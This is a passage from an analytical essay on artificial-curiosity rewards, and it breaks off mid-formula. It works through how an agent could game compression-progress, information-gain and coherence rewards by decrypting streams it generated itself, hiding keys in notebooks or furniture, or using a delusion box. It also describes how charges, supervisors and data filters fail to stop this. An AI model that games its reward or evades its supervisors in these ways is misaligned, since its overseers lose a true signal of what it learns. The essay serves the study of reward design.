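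If a designer forced the compressor to accept every description the agent has good reason to believe correct, the problem with falling objects would return. An agent with good reason to believe that a short law exists would get credit for the law before finding it, and so would earn almost nothing for finding it.

### A flat charge for every step

Since logarithms are so small, a designer might instead subtract a fixed amount of reward for each computing step. In *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for curious agents with limited resources, Csaky (2026) proposes an objective of this kind, which rewards learning progress and subtracts weighted penalties for observation, action, computation and memory. Computation can be measured in arithmetic operations, tokens (units of text) used for deliberation, or learning updates.

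(Csaky's reward scores each update on the observations that come after it. The order used so far, with the stream first and the key second, would therefore earn nothing. The agent could simply reverse it and look at each key just before the stream arrives, so that learning the key improves its predictions of what follows.)

Let the charge be c bits per step, and suppose the agent spends s steps on each bit of a stream, including the steps for decrypting it and for measuring the old and new compressors. One cycle of farming then brings in

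L − n − c × s × L bits.

The key is tiny compared with the stream, so n hardly matters, and farming earns a net reward as long as c is less than about 1/s. A real discovery that saves B bits and takes W steps earns B − c × W, which is positive as long as c is less than B/W. A charge just high enough to stop farming will therefore also stop all learning that takes more than s steps per bit saved.

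Most learning probably takes more steps per bit than decryption. Decryption needs a fixed and fairly small amount of work per bit, because people design ciphers to be fast, while finding a law means trying many ideas that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that farming takes 20 steps per bit, and that discovering the law of falling objects took a billion steps and saved 800,000 bits, as in the earlier example, or 1,250 steps per bit. A charge of 1/20 of a bit per step stops the farming, but it also deducts 50 million bits for a discovery that saved 800,000. For the discovery to break even, the charge has to fall to 1/1,250 of a bit per step, and the farming agent then keeps 98.4 per cent of its reward.

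The agent can also lower s by choosing a generator that takes less computation. If something simpler than AES already defeats its compressor, the agent can use that instead, so the designer would have to base the charge on the generator that works with the least computation. Puzzles with partly random keys make little difference. Searching for a 40-bit key takes about 69 trials per bit of a gigabyte stream, but a 30-bit key takes only 0.07, and a longer stream spreads the search over more bits.

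When both compressors are measured on a growing history, farming takes more and more steps per bit of reward if the streams stay the same length. After 1,000 one-gigabyte streams, each new reward of 8 billion bits requires two passes over 8 trillion bits. The agent can avoid this growth by making every stream twice as long as the one before. The history is then at most about twice as long as the newest stream, so two passes over it take at most about four times as many steps per new bit as a single pass over the stream.

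Charging for observations has the same defect as charging for steps. Farming earns nearly one bit of reward per bit observed, while studying the falling objects earns 0.8. With a charge of 0.9 bits per observed bit, the net reward would still be positive for farming but negative for studying the falling objects.

Schmidhuber writes that the controller will get bored with data when making them compressible takes more effort than making other data compressible. He presumably had in mind an agent that puts off hopelessly difficult problems. With the device available, though, almost everything else takes more effort per bit saved than the next encrypted stream, so this boredom would drive the agent towards the device.

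### Budgets and supervised play

Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2013) extended the theory to other resources in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*. They argue that a machine should try to use less energy and time as well as describe its input in fewer bits. They say time must be measured with an external clock, because a count of processor cycles doesn't show how fast the hardware is. In their account, a machine fails at a goal as soon as it exceeds its limit for any resource, such as a deadline or an energy budget.

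Unlike the flat charge, a budget doesn't cancel out the reward for slow discoveries. But an agent maximizing compression progress within a fixed budget will still choose farming, because it saves the most bits per step.

The drive to save time could even make farming faster. Steunebrink and colleagues apply their proposal to AERA, an existing architecture that can compile parts of its own knowledge into faster code once they have proved useful and reliable. A decryption routine that the agent uses every day without error would be an ideal candidate for compiling. This would reduce the time spent on each bit, so the designer would have to raise the charge again to stop the farming.

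Their proposal does include a safeguard, which is a human supervisor. They divide the machine's activity into work, play and "dreaming". During work it pursues its users' goals and doesn't explore. It explores during play, when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to reach them. It dreams when nobody can supervise it, and they then disconnect it from its surroundings and let it process what it has stored. They want someone to watch the machine at play partly because much of what it could explore has nothing to do with its purpose, and they expect that person to interrupt and suggest something more constructive. A supervisor who noticed the machine decrypting its own streams could redirect it in this way, however long the streams took to compute.

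## Requiring the data to arrive through the environment

A supervisor who found the agent decrypting its own streams would probably object that it had made the data itself. The designers could respond by rewarding only progress on data from the environment. This could mean that the data must come through the agent's senses, that the agent must not have computed them, or that the agent's choices must not have caused them. These conditions differ greatly in how they affect farming and ordinary learning.

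### Data that come through the senses

A stream that the agent computes but keeps internal never enters its history, so it already earns nothing under Schmidhuber's rule. The agent can still get a stream into its history without using its senses by acting it out, such as by raising a finger for each 1 and lowering it for each 0. In a 1997 design, Schmidhuber treated the programs' internal storage as part of the environment, so a stream could count as environmental data as soon as it was written there.

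Scoring only sensory input would close both routes, but it would not stop Yudkowsky's device, which is a separate object that shows its output to the agent. It would not stop Rayhawk's version either, because an agent that runs the generator internally can display the output on a screen and watch it.

Requiring the data to arrive through the environment slows farming to the 100,000 bits per second that Schmidhuber assumes for human senses. An agent that executes 10 trillion operations per second, and needs 20 operations to farm each bit, could farm 500 billion bits per second internally. At that rate, it would finish a human lifetime's 300 trillion bits in ten minutes. Having to use its senses makes it 5 million times slower.

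This limit helps designers who add the curiosity reward to a task reward, because an hour of farming can earn at most about 360 million bits. If an hour-long task earns 1,000 points, they can make farming earn less than the task by counting each bit as less than 1/360,000 of a point. Without the limit, they would have to lower that weight whenever the agent got a faster processor. But with a weight this low, discovering the law of falling objects, which saved 800,000 bits in the earlier example, would earn only about 2 points.

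Even at this speed, farming remains the best use of the agent's senses because it earns more per observed bit than studying the falling objects. The agent also has a reason to replace its sensors, since a data link that carries 10 billion bits per second can deliver a human lifetime's worth of input in a little over eight hours.

### Data that the agent did not compute

The designers could instead disqualify any data that the agent computed, but then they have to decide where the agent ends. Suppose it rents a computer, which generates the key and encrypts the stream. The survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) acknowledges that using tools and external memory could count as interaction with the environment, but treats both as parts of the agent, partly because using a tool often takes a single call. By that convention, the rented computer is part of the agent, so its streams earn no reward,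 but neither do the results of a climate simulation that the agent runs on the same machine.

The agent could also ask another agent to send it an encrypted gigabyte today and the key tomorrow. The other agent then does all the computing. If the designers accept the reply as data from the environment, the agent can meet the condition by sending one message. If they reject it because the agent asked for it, they must also reject the exercises that a student requests from a teacher.

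A more precise test would depend on what the agent has stored, regardless of where the computing took place. Before scoring a stream, the system could give the old compressor everything in the controller's memory. An agent that had chosen the key would then earn nothing by revealing it, because the old compressor would already have it. The test fails when the device draws the key, because the key was never in the agent's memory. It also fails when the agent writes the key in a notebook, erases it from memory, watches the stream and then reads the notebook.

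Counting the notebook as memory would deal with that last case, and there is a serious argument for doing so. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can do the job of biological memory and should count as part of the cognitive system. The same work compares a notebook to the external storage where AI agents keep logs and facts.

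But an agent can store memories in parts of its environment that nobody would call a notebook. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner does for a reader. They prove that a history containing an artifact can drop at least one observation without losing any information about the next one. In their simulations, agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than an agent with 64 that could not. Nobody had designed these agents to store anything outside themselves. A farming agent could store its key in the arrangement of the furniture, so a designer who wanted to count all its memory would have to include the room.

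### Whether embedded agency is to blame

A commenter on an online forum has suggested that the device looks like a failure of embedded agency, not a flaw in the idea behind the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts embedded agents with the agents in traditional models, which are separate from their environment and act on it from outside. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and it has to think of itself as another physical system whose parts can change or work against each other.

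The farming agent seems to predict correctly what the device will do, how its own compressor will respond and how much reward will follow. An agent cleanly separated from its environment would also farm. Schmidhuber names Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as the best possible controller for the curiosity reward, and he assumes that it works with a compressor of limited power. AIXI is separate from its world by definition. If it could build the device, it would have every reason to, and it could also work out the key and pass it to the compressor through its actions.

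(Whether AIXI would break down as an embedded agent is less clear than people tend to assume. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports finding no solid formal proof that it would, and getting both positive and negative results in joint work with Hutter.)

The commenter has a stronger case if the goal is meant to be understanding a world that exists independently of the agent, because the device doesn't help with that. But Schmidhuber's formula doesn't express that goal, since it rewards shorter descriptions of the history wherever the history came from. A better theory of embedded agents wouldn't change the formula. Embeddedness does explain why the obvious amendment, "don't count what the agent made", is so hard to write down.

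### Data that the agent did not cause

The strictest condition would exclude the device, the rented computer and the puzzle sent on request, since in each case the data exist because the agent wanted them. It would also exclude experiments, since a physicist who drops a ball causes the measurements that follow, and an astronomer who points a telescope causes the image.

Schmidhuber introduced the controller so that the agent could cause its data. He complains that traditional unsupervised learning, which looks for regularities in data without a teacher, only analyses the data it is given, whereas scientists choose their experiments and babies choose their toys. He also writes that many physicists invent experiments to create data governed by unknown laws. If the agent earned no reward from data it caused, it would have no reason to act.

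Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built something close to this condition for a related problem. A program that recommends news can improve its score by predicting clicks better or by making its audience easier to predict. They wanted to remove the incentive to change the audience. In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, and the best guess for both is zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable later, so a learner can accept a worse score now to get easier data later. Learners didn't do this under ordinary training, but they often did when an outer loop copied the most successful ones.

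Their remedy, context swapping, rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner has usually moved on before it can benefit from its changes. It worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news service. Applied to farming, it would move an agent away before the stream it had ordered arrived, but it would also move away an agent that had planted seeds before it could see what grew. The designers could let each agent stay longer, but a stay long enough for an experiment is also long enough for a farming cycle of the same length. Context swapping also wouldn't work for a robot in the physical world, because there is no second copy of its environment.

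### Noise that the agent can switch on

Research on curiosity has often done the opposite and rewarded agents for what they can influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an earlier method that measures prediction errors only on features meant to capture what the agent can affect. This screens out a television that shows noise on its own, but not one the agent controls with a remote. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this with a television in a maze and an action that let the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents consistently reached the goal after long enough training.

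*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combined a reward for learning about the environment with one for empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes. The combination generally matched or outperformed either reward alone, while agents rewarded only for empowerment explored poorly. A farming device that responded to requests would score well on empowerment.

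Other methods try to filter out noise even when the agent produces it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the predictor a learned summary of the unpredictable part of each outcome, so that this part eventually earns no reward. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) trains several predictors on the same data and rewards the agent for going where they disagree, minus what earlier steps of the same planned route already explain. Once the predictors have seen enough pure noise, they all settle on the same average guess, so the noise earns no reward. In grid worlds with a distractor that depended on the agent's actions, the success rates of methods without such a group of predictors fell almost to zero, while *CIG* kept solving the tasks.

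*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) comes closest to Schmidhuber's reward. It distinguishes noise that is already present from noise that the agent triggers, and handles both by rewarding improvement. A second network estimates how large an error the previous version of the model would have made, and the agent earns the difference between that estimate and the current model's error. An agent with a far stronger model than the paper's could keep collecting this reward by having the device reveal the key halfway through each stream. After the reveal, the second network would still predict errors as large as those in the first half, but the updated model would make almost none.

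All these filters depend in some way on what the agent can predict or learn, not on who caused the data. That is sensible for televisions, but it lets encrypted streams through.

### Regularities that would have held anyway

A narrower condition could allow experiments by requiring only that the regularity, rather than the data, not depend on what the agent does. A physicist who drops a ball causes it to fall, but the law of gravity would have held whatever the physicist did. The key to a stream the agent generates would fail this condition, because it describes only that stream, which would not exist if the agent had done something else.

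Viteri and colleagues give a precise account of exploration along these lines, asking how well the history from one way of acting could stand in for what the agent would have seen had it acted differently. Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display permanently off. The display responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases.

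An agent that inspects can simulate everything it missed on the display, because it knows the display's rule. If it plays instead, it can't work out the answer it skipped, because the alarm may still ring no matter how long it has been silent. Inspecting is therefore strictly better by this standard, though an agent rewarded for empowerment chooses to play. The farming device is like the display, because anyone who knows the cipher can draw a random key and generate the same kind of stream, so watching the device adds nothing.

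This conclusion depends on the device generating a new key on request. If the key was already inside the device, it is a fact about the world, and reading it counts as learning. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at a sealed device.

Viteri and colleagues prove that compression progress can't settle such questions from the history alone. In their example, one of two buttons shows a bit that identifies which of two possible worlds the agent is in, and the other shows a coin flip. Every later observation repeats the first one. For any way of pressing the buttons, the agent's expected reward is therefore the same whichever button is informative. They conclude that, for any ideal compressor fixed in advance, an agent can earn the maximum reward in at least one of the two arrangements by first pressing the coin-flip button, which teaches it nothing. To rule this out, the agent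 needs information about which worlds are possible and how they differ.

Even with that information, the calculation is hard. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but show that no general algorithm can compute it. They also tested simplified versions in 22 small problems, each with only four or eight possible worlds and three steps of action, whereas an agent in an open-ended world has no such short list of possibilities. The version that minimised average simulation error beat a reward based on changes in the agent's beliefs in 18 problems, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark of theirs had produced no wins.

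The system could instead reward only regularities that also hold in a second trial under different circumstances, as gravity does when the agent drops another ball the next day. The device uses a new key for each request, so the agent would be rewarded once for learning the cipher and never for finding a key. But the agent could build or find a device with a long numbered list of secret keys, each weak enough to guess. Request 17 would then produce the same stream every time, so its key would pass the repetition test, and request 18 would be a new puzzle.

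The designers could reply that the list is arbitrary, but the link between each key and its stream, like each digit of π, is a mathematical fact that holds whatever the agent does. Neither would count by Viteri and colleagues' standard, because mathematical facts are the same in every possible world and an agent with unlimited computing time could derive them without observing anything. A bounded agent would then also earn nothing for proving a theorem, although Schmidhuber lists pure mathematicians among the people his reward is supposed to explain.

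## Paying for information about the world

Viteri and colleagues needed a list of possible worlds to determine whether the agent learned anything from an observation. A designer who can supply such a list can also base the reward on it. The agent keeps a probability for every world on the list and earns reward when an observation changes those probabilities. An agent that reasons perfectly then earns almost no reward from encrypted streams.

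### Reward for changes in belief

Schmidhuber tried a reward of this kind in 1995, together with Storck and Hochreiter, for worlds in which the same action can have different results. By Schmidhuber's account, it was proportional to the relative entropy between the predictor's probabilities before and after new observations. Applied to beliefs about worlds, this quantity is the information gain:

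information gain = sum over all worlds of new belief × log₂(new belief / old belief).

Suppose a lamp stands in one of eight rooms, and the agent considers each room equally likely. A glimpse of light then rules out all but two rooms. The probability of each rises from 1/8 to 1/2, so the gain is 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent then watches a screen of white noise, the noise is equally likely whichever of the two rooms holds the lamp, so the probabilities don't change and the gain is zero.

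Baldi and Itti called this quantity "Bayesian surprise" in 2005 and found that it explained some patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier approaches did. Schmidhuber treats it as a probabilistic variant of compression progress, because relative entropy converts directly into bits saved. But for an ideal reasoner observing encrypted streams, the two rewards differ by a factor of about 60 million.

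### Two knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau made knowledge the agent's only goal. He wanted an agent that explores its world as well as possible without a teacher to reward it. Reinforcement learners normally have to divide their time between exploring and collecting reward. Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this conflict because it collects reward by exploring.

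The 2011 agent's hypotheses are computer programs. Each describes a complete deterministic world, which returns one definite observation for any sequence of actions. A program of l bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ˡ, so simpler worlds count for more. Each observation eliminates the programs that would have printed something else, and the agent chooses its actions to eliminate as much weight as it can. One version of its utility is −log₂ of the weight that remains. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports the main theorem, that in every deterministic computable world the value of the agent's behaviour converges to the best value any behaviour could achieve.

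Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to worlds that involve chance. The agent's hypotheses give probabilities for observations, and its utility is its information gain. One can calculate this gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. That entropy is roughly the number of bits the agent still needs to identify the world. The drop equals the relative entropy on average, though not at every step. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the 2011 and 2013 definitions coincide if all the worlds are deterministic.

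The 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which is close to the standard Viteri and colleagues use. A Bayesian agent that pursues ordinary reward generally doesn't meet that standard. The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps. An agent rewarded only for predicting well might stay in a place where every observation is the same, like Schmidhuber's dark room, but there is nothing to learn there.

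### What a key is worth

The agent's belief in the true world starts at some prior probability w and can never exceed 1. Suppose we measure progress at each step by log₂(new belief / old belief). Over a lifetime the intermediate beliefs cancel, as the code lengths did in the formula for compression progress, which leaves

total rise = log₂(final belief / w) ≤ log₂(1/w).

Unlike the formula for compression progress, this one has no term that grows as new data come in.

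In the earlier example, the cipher program and display format took 5,000 bits and the key took 128. Leaving aside the rest of the world, the prior probability of this device with this key is about 2⁻⁵¹²⁸. An agent rewarded for information gain can therefore earn about 5,128 bits from the first cycle and 128 from each later one, or 133,000 bits after 1,000 cycles. By then, an agent rewarded for compression progress would have earned nearly 8 trillion bits, 133,000 short of its ceiling. This shortfall equals the total information gain because compression progress rewards the bits that compression removes, while information gain rewards the bits that remain.

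An ideal reasoner that knows the device doesn't need to be shown the key, because it can work out the key from slightly more than 128 bits of a new stream. It then learns nothing from the rest of the gigabyte or from being shown the key. Revealing the key was unnecessary for the same reason when only program length counted.

The agent can't calculate its rise in belief in the true world, because it doesn't know which world that is. It has to use the information gain, which averages over all of its beliefs. By its own estimate, the most it can expect in total is the entropy of its prior, or 128 bits for 2¹²⁸ equally likely keys. In some worlds the steps add up to more than that. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove that with K equally likely hypotheses, the gains a predictor expects from step to step add up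 on average to at most

6 ln² K + 14 ln K + 8,

whichever hypothesis is true. Their unit is about 1.44 bits, so for 2¹²⁸ keys the limit is about 70,000 bits. They also construct cases in which the sum exceeds ½ ln² K − 1, or about 5,700 bits for the same K, by letting only one hypothesis at a time disagree with the overall prediction. A cipher doesn't behave like that, since each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining keys. And even 70,000 bits is less than a hundred-thousandth of 8 billion.

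(Lattimore and colleagues' predictor only watches. The limit also holds for an agent with any fixed rule for choosing actions, because the rule and a hypothesis together settle the probability of everything the agent will see. With infinitely many hypotheses, a similar limit requires a prior with finite entropy. The prior that weights all computable worlds by program length has infinite entropy, so an agent that uses it can expect to keep learning forever. Its belief in the true world still can't rise by more than log₂(1/w).)

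Designers could use the fact that information becomes scarcer. Leike and Hutter describe Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pursues ordinary reward. Although the threshold falls over time, the share of steps spent exploring shrinks towards zero. An agent that earned compression progress from data it made itself would never run short of progress to earn.

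If the agent picks the key itself, the gain is zero. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau says more generally that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

This assumes that the agent remembers what it did. An agent that wrote the key in a notebook and erased it from memory could learn it again, and its reward would then depend on the formula. If the reward is the drop in entropy, the agent loses 128 bits when it forgets the key and regains them when it reads the notebook. Relative entropy is never negative, so if the system uses that instead and calculates it only when observations arrive, the agent earns 128 bits each time it forgets the key and rereads it, and loses nothing for forgetting.

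### Keys drawn from coin flips

Suppose instead that the device makes each key by flipping a physical coin 128 times. The agent hasn't chosen the key, and if the flips are truly random, it couldn't work out the result in advance, however long it reasoned.

The 2011 agent gains information from every coin flip. It considers only deterministic worlds, so a world where the next flip lands heads is different from one where it lands tails, and seeing the result eliminates about half of the remaining weight. A fresh key gives the agent 128 bits of information, and it can always ask for another. But it has no reason to use the cipher, which spreads those 128 bits over 8 billion bits of observation. It gets far more information per bit observed by watching the coin itself or a television tuned to no channel, where each random bit gives a full bit of information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this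 agent might stare at such a screen forever.

(If Schmidhuber is right that the apparent randomness in physics comes from a short, fast program, the agent would eventually look away. As an ideal reasoner, it would identify the program after roughly as many flips as the program has bits, and could predict all the rest.)

Leike and Hutter give another case in which this agent could mistake surprise for knowledge. The agent is in one of two possible worlds and has two actions. The first action ends the world nine times out of ten before anything appears, and otherwise shows a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. The second action ends the world half the time, and otherwise shows a 0 in both worlds. Unless the designer corrects for worlds that end, the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the second, even though it can't reveal which world the agent is in.

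The 2013 agent can consider the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with heads and tails each at probability 1/2. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), distinguish two reasons an agent may fail to predict an observation. It may not know which hypothesis is true, or the true hypothesis may leave the result to chance. Information gain measures only the first kind of uncertainty. Once the agent is sure the coin is fair, a flip changes none of its beliefs, so a key made of flips earns it no reward. This agrees with the result of Orseau and colleagues that their agent doesn't treat noise as information.

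The table gives the reward in bits for about 8 billion bits of observation. Each agent already knows how the device works and that the coin is fair, and the knowledge-seeking agents are ideal reasoners.

| Data | Compression progress, bounded agent | 2011 agent (deterministic worlds) | 2013 agent (worlds with chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0 | 8 billion | 0 |
| Encrypted stream, key from coin flips | 8 billion | 128 | 0 |
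| Encrypted stream, key installed at the factory | 8 billion | 128 | 128 |
| Encrypted stream, key chosen by the agent | 8 billion | 0 | 0 |

The loophole therefore closes for the 2013 agent only if it regards the keys as chance. Suppose it assigns a 1 per cent probability to the factory having stored a list of 1,000 random keys in the device, and 99 per cent to coin flips. Both hypotheses give every possible key the same probability, so the agent can't find out which is true by looking at more keys. But it still learns from each new key what the list would contain if there were one, and its reward for this is 1 per cent of 128 bits, or 1.28 bits. If it were certain that the list existed, it would earn the full 128. Two agents that make identical predictions can thus earn different rewards because they describe the same device differently.

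At 128 bits per gigabyte this is a minor problem, and a list in a device is at least a fact about the world. But information gain doesn't depend on whether a fact is worth knowing. An agent that reads 1,000 serial numbers of 128 bits each earns far more than one that discovers a law of physics with a 500-bit description.

### The delusion box

An agent can also shape its own observations more directly than through encryption. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step the agent sends the box a program, and the box applies it to the incoming observation before the agent sees it.

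An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the highest possible reward. If it would earn r on average without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it switches the box on at the latest when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 1/2. An agent whose goal is to see a certain observation sets the box to show it. An agent whose goal is to predict correctly sets the box to show something predictable, and so no longer sees the world.

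The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. In every world that contains a box, the same program would make it print the same output, so the output can't eliminate any of those worlds. While the box is printing, it also hides the observations that could. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

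The argument gives that conclusion only limited support. Ring and Orseau mostly give arguments for their statements rather than formal proofs, and their statement about the delusion box concerns an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Their knowledge-seeking agent also considers only deterministic worlds, so a real source of noise could hold its attention even though the box does not. Orseau grants in the interview that one could call this self-delusion.

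They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the box guarantees it full reward as long as it survives. The knowledge-seeking agent must also protect its code, but it learns nothing just by staying intact, so it still has to explore.

### Programs the agent has not run

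All these agents work out every consequence of what they know, which no machine can do if the list contains all computable worlds. Leike and Hutter prove that an algorithm can approach nearly optimal knowledge-seeking, in that its answers eventually stop changing, but in general one can't tell when they have stopped.

Without this ability, Orseau's argument that an agent already knows what it would put into the world fails. A bounded agent can spend a second writing a program that takes an hour to run. Until the program finishes, the agent doesn't know what it will print, even though the agent wrote it, a situation philosophers call logical uncertainty.

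Suppose the device reveals the key just before the stream, and the reward compares the agent's predictions of the stream before and after the reveal. An ideal reasoner that knows the device expects one of 2¹²⁸ streams, each with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The key makes one of them certain, a gain of 128 bits. A bounded agent can't work through all those streams, so it can do no better than give each coming bit a probability of 1/2. It therefore gives the right stream a probability of 1 in 2^8,000,000,000, and the reveal produces a gain of 8 billion bits. The gain is still limited to log₂(1/prior), but the prior is now so small that this limit no longer keeps the reward small.

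A designer might reward only beliefs about what is inside the device and ignore predictions of what it will print. Learning the key would then earn 128 bits again. But the agent could write a program that fills a memory chip with 8 billion pseudorandom bits, run it without looking, and then read the chip. The chip's contents are a fact about the world. An ideal reasoner would know them in advance and earn nothing, but the agent has limited computing power, so it is uncertain about every bit and earns 8 billion. The designer could let the agent's predictor run the program before scoring, but the agent could then write a program that takes longer than the predictor's time limit.

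Without a measure built for bounded observers, the remaining option is to treat the chip's bits as random, as the 2013 agent treats coin flips. The agent would then earn no reward from the chip, but it would also earn none from many real discoveries, such as the rule that generates the digits of π. Finding that rule can't change any belief of a learner with only statistical hypotheses, so the learner earns nothing. If its hypotheses also cover what particular programs will print, it earns about 3.3 bits for every digit of π it computes, for as long as it continues.

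## Deciding in advance which data count

To a bounded agent, the digits of π look much like the contents of a memory chip filled with pseudorandom bits, so it is hard to write a learning rule that rewards one and not the other. A designer could avoid the problem by choosing in advance which data earn reward. In 2010, Looks proposed this after finding that no way of counting running time protects a bounded agent.

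### Weights for books, faces and random bits

In his scheme, weighted compression progress, the designer gives each kind of data a weight, and the agent's reward is the number of bits it saves times that weight. Generator output gets a weight of zero, and books and pictures of faces get positive weights. The scheme follows from his view that people care what data are about. He thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. He calls the scheme less elegant than Schmidhuber's but perhaps more practical. He doesn't say who should set the weights for a machine, or how.

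Someone would have to write a program that assigns the weight from raw data. Since no efficient program can tell a good pseudorandom generator's output from coin flips, the program would have to give zero weight to everything that looks random, including data that obey an undiscovered law. Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues concede in *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration* that it is difficult in principle to tell a random phenomenon from a pattern the observer fails to catch. If the program instead waited until the agent had found the pattern, it would have to judge whether a short explanation was a law or the generator's key, which is the original problem.

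Weights based on subject matter are easier to assign but also easier to exploit. Suppose portraits have a high weight. An uncompressed colour photograph uses 24 bits for each pixel, eight for each of three colours, and nobody can see a change in the last bit of each colour. An agent can therefore replace those last bits, an eighth of the file, with generator output. A gigabyte of portraits would hide a billion pseudorandom bits, and the agent would collect reward for them when it revealed the key. If the designer excluded those bits, the agent could draw its own portraits and use generator output to set the noses, hair and lighting.

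The designer also needs a weight for data that nobody thought to list. Space probes are sent to find such data, and Graziano and colleagues argue that engineers cannot specify in advance how a probe should study phenomena they did not predict. Their example is a rover that finds temperatures nearly uniform until it drives into a crater. The new pattern earns it reward, and it keeps visiting craters of different shapes until it can predict the temperatures in any of them. The rover would drive past the first crater if unlisted data had a weight of zero, but with a positive weight, a farming agent could earn reward just by making something that wasn't on the list.

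### Paying for data that fit what the agent knows

Graziano and colleagues use a measure that needs no list. *Coherence Progress* (Schaul, Pape and colleagues, 2011) splits Schmidhuber's reward into a part that comes from improving the compressor and a part that comes from the data. It measures the second part with a fixed compressor, such as gzip, which starts from the same state every time. An observation earns reward if it helps this compressor shorten the rest of the history.

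Write L(a) for the code length of some data a. The similarity of a and b is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

similarity = L(a) + L(b) − L(a and b together).

The coherence of a history of observations is the similarity between its two parts, averaged over all the ways of splitting it in two. Coherence progress is the rise in coherence when a new observation arrives. A blank wall adds almost no coherence because it takes almost no bits to encode, and noise adds almost none because it doesn't help to compress anything else.

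Schaul and colleagues tested the measure on Wikipedia articles about animals and films. Starting from the article "Human", a program that always picked the animal article with the highest coherence progress chose "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard". It never picked an empty or scrambled article. When the history contained only films, another film scored higher than an animal, but after a few animals were added, the two scored about the same.

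With the cipher device, whether revealing the key earns reward depends on the compressor. Gzip cannot use the key to compress a gigabyte of encrypted data, so revealing it earns nothing. But gzip cannot express a law of motion either. Graziano and colleagues say that compressors able to capture the world as scientists do would need far more powerful learning methods.

An agent could farm reward again if its fixed compressor could find a key anywhere in the history and apply it. The stream alone takes 8 billion bits and the key alone takes 128, but together they take 5,128, so their similarity is almost 8 billion bits. Half of the ways of dividing the history put a stream and its key on opposite sides, so each cycle raises the average similarity by about 4 billion bits, however many cycles came before. Such a compressor earned nothing from the second key under Schmidhuber's rule, but coherence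 progress rewards savings that come from the data and not from a better compressor.

Graziano and colleagues use a simpler average, taken only over cuts that divide the history into an earlier and a later part. If each key directly follows its stream, a cut can separate at most one stream from its key, and the agent's total reward never exceeds about 8 billion bits. The agent can get around this limit by showing 1,000 streams first and then all 1,000 keys. Most cuts then separate hundreds of pairs, and the total comes to about 4 trillion bits.

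The agent doesn't need a cipher to earn endless reward. Schaul and colleagues calculate the reward for repeatedly seeing the same incompressible string of n bits. The agent earns n/2 bits for the first repeat, n/4 for the next, then n/8, so the string soon becomes boring. An agent could instead flip coins to make new strings and show itself each one exactly twice. With strings of 80,000 bits, it would earn about 40,000 bits per pair, even if the compressor were gzip. Schmidhuber's rule gives no reward for this once the compressor has learned to copy, because the second showing takes almost no bits to encode when it arrives.

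(In the Wikipedia test, repeated articles never scored higher than new ones. One possible reason is a compressor with a short memory. Gzip, for instance, looks back only about 32,000 characters and would miss a repeat of a longer article.)

### A test that the agent cannot touch

Both schemes still score the agent on its own history, to which it can add whatever it likes. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) instead score the agent on a sealed audit, a fixed test distribution that it can neither choose nor alter. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The agent may train on anything, but its reward depends only on how well it predicts examples from the audit.

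Let E(t) be the average code length of an audit example under the agent's model after update t. Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the log-loss. The reward for an update is

r(t) = E(t−1) − E(t),

and it is negative if the model gets worse, which also cancels any reward from forgetting and relearning. Over T updates the total is

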